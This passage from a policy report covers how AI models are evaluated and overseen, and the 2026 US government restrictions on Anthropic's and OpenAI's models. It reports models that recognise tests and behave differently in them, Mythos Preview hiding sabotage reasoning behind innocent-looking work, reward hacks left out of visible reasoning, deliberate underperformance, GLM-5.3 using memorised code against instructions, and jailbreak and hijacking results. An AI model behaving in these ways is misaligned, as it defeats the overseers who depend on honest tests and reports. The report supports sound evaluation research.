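The effect can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. The tests used long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the success rate substantially, and a false purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from the correct one. The gap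 between tests and real work was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. A model's behaviour may therefore depend less on whether it knows it is being tested than on what it infers the testers want.

This result comes from one company's models and one kind of task, so an agency can't use it to correct scores for other companies' models or other kinds of task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Either better training or better recognition of the test would explain the improvement. Outsiders should be slow to accept either explanation while the two organisations with the most access to the evidence disagree.

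### More realistic tests

The obvious way to make models less likely to suspect a test is to make it look like real work. In 2025, UK AISI used Petri, a testing framework released by Anthropic, to build a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. AISI found that models considered whether they were being tested much less often with this tool than with Petri alone.

But a model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognise one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models would sabotage safety research, therefore examined both how often models raised the possibility of a test and how well they could tell tests from real use. UK AISI had already compared its scenarios with records of its own staff using a coding agent. In April 2026, it reported that every model it tested, including Mythos Preview,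 could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when prompted to do so. Realism had reduced the suspicion that models expressed, but they could still detect differences from real use. The 96% figure eight months later suggests that realism doesn't always reduce expressed suspicion.

Making tests realistic also takes a lot of work, because real systems are full of old files, half-finished work and other people, and testers have to invent all of this by hand or copy it from somewhere. Realism can be dangerous too, as UK AISI's July incident showed.

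### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can search it for signs of bad intent or suspicion of being tested. UK AISI learned this way that Mythos 5.2 reasoned about being evaluated. If the reasoning shows that a model refused an order only because it suspected a test, testers know not to count the refusal as good behaviour.

The method works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions, and there is growing evidence that it sometimes doesn't. UK AISI placed models in the middle of tasks where they had already reasoned about sabotage, and looked at the cases where they continued. In 65% of these cases, Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions, as it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as innocent. The rate for two earlier Claude models was 5–8%. The institute doesn't know the cause.

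Models also need less written reasoning than they used to. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among tested models was about six minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down could in principle decide how to respond to a test without leaving a trace. Recent models are better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it without being told to.

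Training can make the problem worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analysed a small training run where the model's visible reasoning affected its reward. At the start, the model's reasoning left out 11.2% of its "reward hacks", in which it gets a good score without doing the task properly. By the end, it left out 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the share stayed roughly constant. Google did not use this run for any production model, but the experiment shows why testers should ask how a developer trained a model before they trust what it writes.

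*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning. Tools that read a model's internal activity, like those behind Anthropic's 43% figure, don't depend on what the model writes, but they require access that government testers seldom have.

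### Checking for deliberate underperformance

A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, so that testers underestimate it. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found that models could do this when prompted but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Models have changed a great deal in the year since. The assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

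To look for sandbagging, testers can search the model's reasoning for a plan to fail, or look for odd patterns, such as getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. With deeper access, they can also use a short round of fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability. But a model that wasn't sandbagging may also improve quickly once it learns the format, so a sudden jump in its score doesn't prove that it was underperforming on purpose. The distinction often doesn't matter for a safety decision, because the model has the ability either way.

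In December 2025 UK AISI published an "auditing game" that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose. One team prepares sandbagging models, and another tries to tell them apart from ordinary ones. The organisers know which models are sandbagging, so they can count misses and false alarms, which nobody can do with a new frontier model. However, a model trained to sandbag may do it differently from one that learned to by itself.

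### Comparing tests with real use

None of these remedies lets testers confirm that a model will behave the same after release. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control, and that control should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company already combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which people try to make the model misbehave. It also sets out the limits of each method.

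OpenAI has also begun to track the gap between its tests and real use. That is probably the best available check, because it measures what the model did instead of relying on arguments about what the model believed. But it requires records of how customers use the model, which the developer holds. UK AISI had to substitute its own staff's coding sessions, which can show how a model behaves for a few government researchers but provide much less evidence of how it behaves for everyone else.

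## Measuring released models, including China's open-weight ones

CAISI usually has to wait until Chinese models are released, but it can then test many of them thoroughly, because leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, and the centre has since issued at least six reports.

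### What open weights permit and prevent

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It didn't need Z.ai's consent, and Z.ai couldn't see the questions. CAISI's unpublished questions are probably safer in a test of a Chinese open-weight model than in a test of a closed American one, which CAISI runs through an online service. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat the test on an identical model.

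Besides making a recall impossible, publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's other controls, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Monitoring, classifiers and account bans work only when users reach the model through the developer's servers. People who have the weights can often also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. CAISI's safeguard tests on these models measure how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts alone, so they give only a lower bound on the danger.

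The reports usually come too late to influence a release. CAISI published its findings on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, about three weeks after the weights came out. But developers sometimes make a model available shortly before they release its weights. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 through its own service and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In July, UK AISI and CAISI used a similar interval to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their results four days before the weights were due.

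### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI compared it with two leading American models and one smaller, cheaper one. The figures are percentages, except in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
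| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
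| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All five | Estimated ability | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The estimates differ largely because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all the mathematics tests but was far behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't drop those DeepSeek did well on.

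The centre used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it first reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. All the models used the same simple agent software on the longer tasks. CAISI limited each attempt by "weighted tokens":

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, but rereads them so often that its total input is 10 million. This counts as 415,000 weighted tokens, within the 500,000 limit for SWE-Bench Verified. The limit for the hacking test and PortBench was one million.

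### Combining tests and comparing costs

The ability estimate in the last row uses the item response method that CAISI also applies to hacking. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, both in points, then

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*δ* − *θ*)/400)).

With its lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

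The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models, but in the table DeepSeek V4 was better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics and worse at hacking. CAISI also gave the five domains equal weight, so hacking counted for a fifth of the overall estimate, even though DeepSeek V4's hacking result came from one incomplete test. For GLM-5.2, CAISI calculated a separate hacking estimate, which is more useful to someone worried about attacks.

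To compare DeepSeek V4's cost with an American model's, CAISI looked for one that was neither much worse on public tests nor much more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI compared what each model cost to run on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Price lists alone would have been misleading. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75, but much less for input that its servers had recently processed. If the lower rate applied to everything the agent in the example above reread, the agent would cost about $1.36 with DeepSeek V4 and $1.54 with GPT-5.4 mini.

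### What the margins of error cover

The "±" sign doesn't always mean the same thing in CAISI's reports. The ability estimates for DeepSeek V4 have 95% confidence intervals, while the benchmark scores for GLM-5.2 have standard errors, which are about half as wide. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. The standard error is

√(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) ≈ 2.9 percentage points,

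so the 95% interval is about 5.7 points either way. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 48.4%, with a standard error of 3.0. If the errors are independent, the gap between the models is 9.1 points with a margin of 8.2, just enough to show a real difference. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and DeepSeek V4 43.8%, a gap far too small to rank them.

These margins account for random variation but not for the tester's decisions. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. On ExploitBench, where models try to attack Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint study with UK AISI later that month.

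NIST's guidance document AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. This matters because a score can be used to report how well an AI model did on these 285 challenges or to estimate how well it would do on hacking challenges in general. The general estimate is less certain, since a different 285 challenges might have been easier or harder.

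In the joint study, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, but with so few tasks, its true success rate could still be 7%.

### Held-out questions and cheating

CAISI includes held-out tests, whose questions developers shouldn't have seen, to guard against memorised answers. These include CAISI's own PortBench and the semi-private part of the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. If a model does much better on public tests than on held-out ones, testers have reason to suspect memorisation, though the held-out tests may simply measure a different skill.

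Reading the records of a model's work gives more direct evidence. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model could compare the altered program with its memory of the original, which is much easier than understanding why the code is unsafe. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this comparison.

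Testers can't just subtract those runs from the score, because in some of them the memorised code only confirmed what GLM-5.3 had already found. The model hadn't broken any rule either, since Irregular hadn't forbidden the use of memory. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so testers who check only Chinese models for it would make American ones look better than they are.

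In July 2026, NIST began a broader effort to grade models. Its AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to measure performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data exclusive helps only until the questions leak or developers train on similar ones.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI's reports have changed in both findings and subject matter since 2025.

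| Models and date of report | Ability | Safeguards and security | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak than US models | Cost, adoption, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Not covered | Adoption, censorship |
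| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not covered | Cost |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Level with a US model six months older; four months on hacking | Mixed | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Well below the best US models at hacking | Attempted attacks when asked | None |

The security results improved the most. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In 2026 CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model did work, though GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other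 Chinese open-weight models.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten long tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker has no reason to announce a bad motive, so the second result matters more. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, although CAISI scored those answers for detail and did not check whether they were correct.

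UK AISI and CAISI's joint study of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. On The Last Ones, a UK AISI cyber range, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the American models. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and gave their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability a wider uncertainty interval because it was based on a single benchmark.

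In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Z.ai built both versions on the same base model and, in its own description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the whole gain to later training. Other people can also train published weights further, so a test of the released version may understate what the model will eventually do.

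In July UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same. Open-weight models have still become much more dangerous, because the closed models they follow improved so much in the spring.

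### Security and trade rivalry

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the commercial purpose clear when he presented the 2025 DeepSeek report, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's mandate also covers the state of international competition, so some of its measures may not concern safety.

Tests of hacking ability clearly bear on security, and so do the hijacking tests, since a hijacked agent can send a customer's passwords to a thief. Mathematics scores mostly measure general ability. Download counts measure market share, although they also indicate how many people a security flaw could affect. Later in 2025, DeepSeek's downloads were up nearly 1,000% since January. A month after its release, however, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

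A model's price matters for security as well as trade, because an attacker can make more attempts with a cheaper model for the same money. UK AISI estimated that one long run on a cyber range cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. A low price helps an attacker only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4 did worse on The Last Ones than an American model seven months older.

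Censorship is a concern mainly because of political influence. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not include this test. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) complained to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing these results.

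The rivalry has affected the presentation more visibly than the measurements. UK AISI, which has less stake in American sales, matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, as CAISI did. CAISI has also published findings that don't help American companies. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than a comparable DeepSeek model, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek usually cost less.

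Some private analysts rated the Chinese models higher than CAISI did. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The results probably differ from CAISI's partly because the tests covered different skills. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into attacks (54.4% to 78.0%).

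Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so its comparison needs more independent confirmation than UK AISI's, but CAISI had found similar weaknesses in the previous version of GLM.

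A better objection to CAISI's reports is that they make it hard to separate the effects of a model's nationality from those of its openness. The 2025 reports included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, but every American model in the main score tables for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 was closed. Users can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, so a buyer who switched from GLM-5.2 to an American open-weight model would still have both problems.

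## Who sees the results and what they decide

Test results can go to the developer, other parts of the government, allied governments and the public. In the United States, the public gets the least information. In the summer of 2026, the government restricted new models from two American companies and published no test results for either.

### What each recipient can do

The developer usually gets the most detail, because nobody else can fix a closed model. Often, only the developer describes the results publicly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published a report on those tests, so customers can't find out what the researchers tried or how long they spent.

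Unlike CAISI, CISA can warn hospitals and power companies about a new kind of attack, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports. But these agencies don't automatically see all the results. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) interprets Executive Order 14409 as letting the NSA director choose when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers.

Allied governments can check American findings against their own tests and warn their own companies. They can also publish their results, as UK AISI did after testing the hacking abilities of American models. But an ally's access depends partly on the US government. The export order that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 covered every foreign national so, read literally, it also covered British government testers.

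Published reports let buyers compare products, researchers check the method for mistakes, and legislators ask why an agency did or didn't act. Members of both parties in Congress therefore objected when CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing.

### The instruction to CAISI

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

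The *Journal* linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold some results, such as a working jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed yet, because anyone could use it. It is a weaker reason to withhold scores for hacking ability, because UK AISI and the developers publish such scores anyway, and a foreign intelligence service can learn from the British reports which American model is best at hacking.

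Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on August 13 to complain that CAISI had not published censorship results for Chinese models, although the White House's AI Action Plan had told it to. Khanna also asked why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments, and requested an answer by September 1. The committee's Democrats released the letter.

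### What stopped and what continued

The list of publications on NIST's website shows that CAISI kept publishing throughout the summer and autumn, and Khanna's own letter quotes a report from July. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November, which said the centre "has stopped publishing its research", is therefore wrong if taken literally.

| Kind of publication | Before June 9, 2026 | After June 9, 2026 |
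|---|---|---|
| Reports devoted to an American model | Joint pre-deployment test with UK AISI, late 2024 | None |
| Ability and hacking results for Chinese models | DeepSeek (2025 and 2026), Kimi K2 Thinking | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Censorship results for Chinese models | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking | None for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 |
| Guidance on methods | Statistics, monitoring after release | Incident response, uplift studies |

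The AP's sentence could refer to reports on American models, but CAISI had not been publishing those regularly. The most recent one on NIST's list appeared about 18 months before the reported instruction. Officials may have stopped a report that was nearly ready, but neither Budd nor Khanna named one.

The instruction can't explain the missing censorship results either. CAISI had already left them out of its DeepSeek V4 report, published on May 1, more than five weeks before the *Journal*'s story. Khanna is right that they disappeared, but the decision to drop them was probably made earlier, for some other reason.

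CAISI therefore publishes on the hacking ability of Chinese models, which anyone can download and test, but nothing comparable on unreleased American models, which almost nobody else can test. The reported pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. Officials finished the framework in August, but no report on an American model has followed.

### How Anthropic's models left the market

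On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

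Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter, which Lutnick had signed. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, and it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

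The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that a particular activity requires a licence. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, explains that the power comes from a 2018 law and concerns activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often uses it to stop sales of chip equipment to particular buyers in China. Nobody had seen Commerce apply it to every foreigner at once. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a "strained fit" for the purpose. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

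Anthropic disputed the danger. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but other laboratories could check it because most of those models were commercially available.

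The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the letter on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's explanation, which cites an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion is the export-control term for goods or technology ending up with the wrong user.

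### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case began before release and involved no legal order. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

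About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them, which OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. It adds that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from network defenders and others.

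CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced a public launch for July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

### Whether a test result drove either decision

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
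|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Means | Export licence requirement | Request from two White House offices |
| Concern | A way past Fable's safeguards | Ability similar to Mythos |
| Access in the meantime | None for two weeks, then over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies |
| What officials tested before lifting the limits | New and old safeguards | The model, in further CAISI tests |
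| General release | July 1 (Fable 5) | July 9 |

The administration says it acted on evidence in Anthropic's case. S&P Global (2026) reports the July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. A member of Congress asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the report of those concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

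This answer leaves much unexplained. If CAISI had found the safeguards inadequate before June 12, it is odd that its researchers later agreed, by Anthropic's account, that both the old and new versions were very strong. The letter cited no test and gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because the law doesn't require them to review letters of this type. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

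That judgement may go too far. CAISI may have checked Amazon's finding before the letter went out, and an agency that learns of a serious flaw shouldn't wait for a scheduled test. But the public evidence suggests that an outside company's report prompted the decision, and that the government made at most a quick assessment first.

The term "Mythos-like" describes GPT-5.6's ability, and officials probably based it on something they had seen the model do. They had no formal standard to apply because the classified benchmark and its threshold were still more than a month away. OpenAI assessed the model as below the company's "Critical" level for hacking.

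Tests seem to have mattered more at the end of both episodes than at the beginning. CAISI examined Anthropic's new classifier before Commerce withdrew the letter, and it ran more tests on GPT-5.6 before the public launch. Neither CAISI nor the White House has published the standards the models had to meet.

The finished benchmark would not have settled the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, because it measures how well a model can hack, and the dispute was about how well the model's safeguards worked. UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so the existence of a jailbreak can't separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Anthropic argued that a standard rejecting any model with a jailbreak would stop every new release in the industry.

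The company has proposed a severity scale instead, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Testers would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different attacks it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic is right about the other models. The scale favours Anthropic's position, and a government might weigh the four points differently. Still, with an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued about the score rather than whether a jailbreak existed.

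### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace such improvisation. OpenAI said in June that it had accepted the limited launch while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models. The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but didn't release it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

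The administration has therefore kept an unclassified document from the public after showing it to the companies it is meant to oversee. The document may contain business secrets or security procedures that those companies agreed not to disclose. But officials can't easily argue that all of it is too sensitive for anyone outside the government to read.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be released. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy helps the largest developers, because officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the previews. A small developer that hasn't read the framework doesn't know what a test result would lead to, so it can't plan a launch around one.

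The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* (Hale, 2026) covered the case on September 3. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, while CBS News was reporting that the framework remained hidden. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the cyber director's office had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. The Act's exemption for classified records wouldn't cover an unclassified framework, so the government would need another ground for withholding it.

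### The argument over "de facto licensing"

The United States doesn't license AI models, in the sense of legally requiring permission and penalising anyone who goes ahead without it. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the White House describes every test and meeting as voluntary.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the system is "voluntary" in name only. In his view, it became a licensing regime through a combination of steps: Commerce removed one company's models from the market, and two weeks later another company agreed to a restricted launch that it openly disliked. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president doing this in secret and without limits set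 by Congress. His October article in the legal publication *Lawfare* also uses the phrase "de facto licensing", so the two pieces don't independently support each other.

The order of events is weaker evidence than Conner suggests. According to Axios, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it might have accepted a limited launch even if Commerce had never written to Anthropic.

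Better evidence comes from the administration itself. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the order. He conceded much of the critics' case by describing a penalty for staying out of a voluntary scheme.

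Anthropic's behaviour suggests the same. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a *Politico* report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After the controls ended, it promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside the testers, and significant computing resources. Some of this continued work it had done since 2024, but it made the larger offer just after the government had shut down its best products.

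Commerce's motives for the export order are harder to judge because of an earlier political dispute. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nobody has shown that this influenced Commerce. Just Security's analysis of the order points out that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat it saw and the steps that would remove it.

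Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the large developers may not be victims. The order has no statute behind it, so courts would probably block any attempt to make it compulsory. It works only if companies agree, which they might do because it benefits them. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with trusted partners before public release, so the government and a few companies could share the most powerful models between themselves indefinitely. OpenAI's objection to the GPT-5.6 process suggests, though, that at least one large developer wanted a broad release, since it earns more from millions of customers than from 20.

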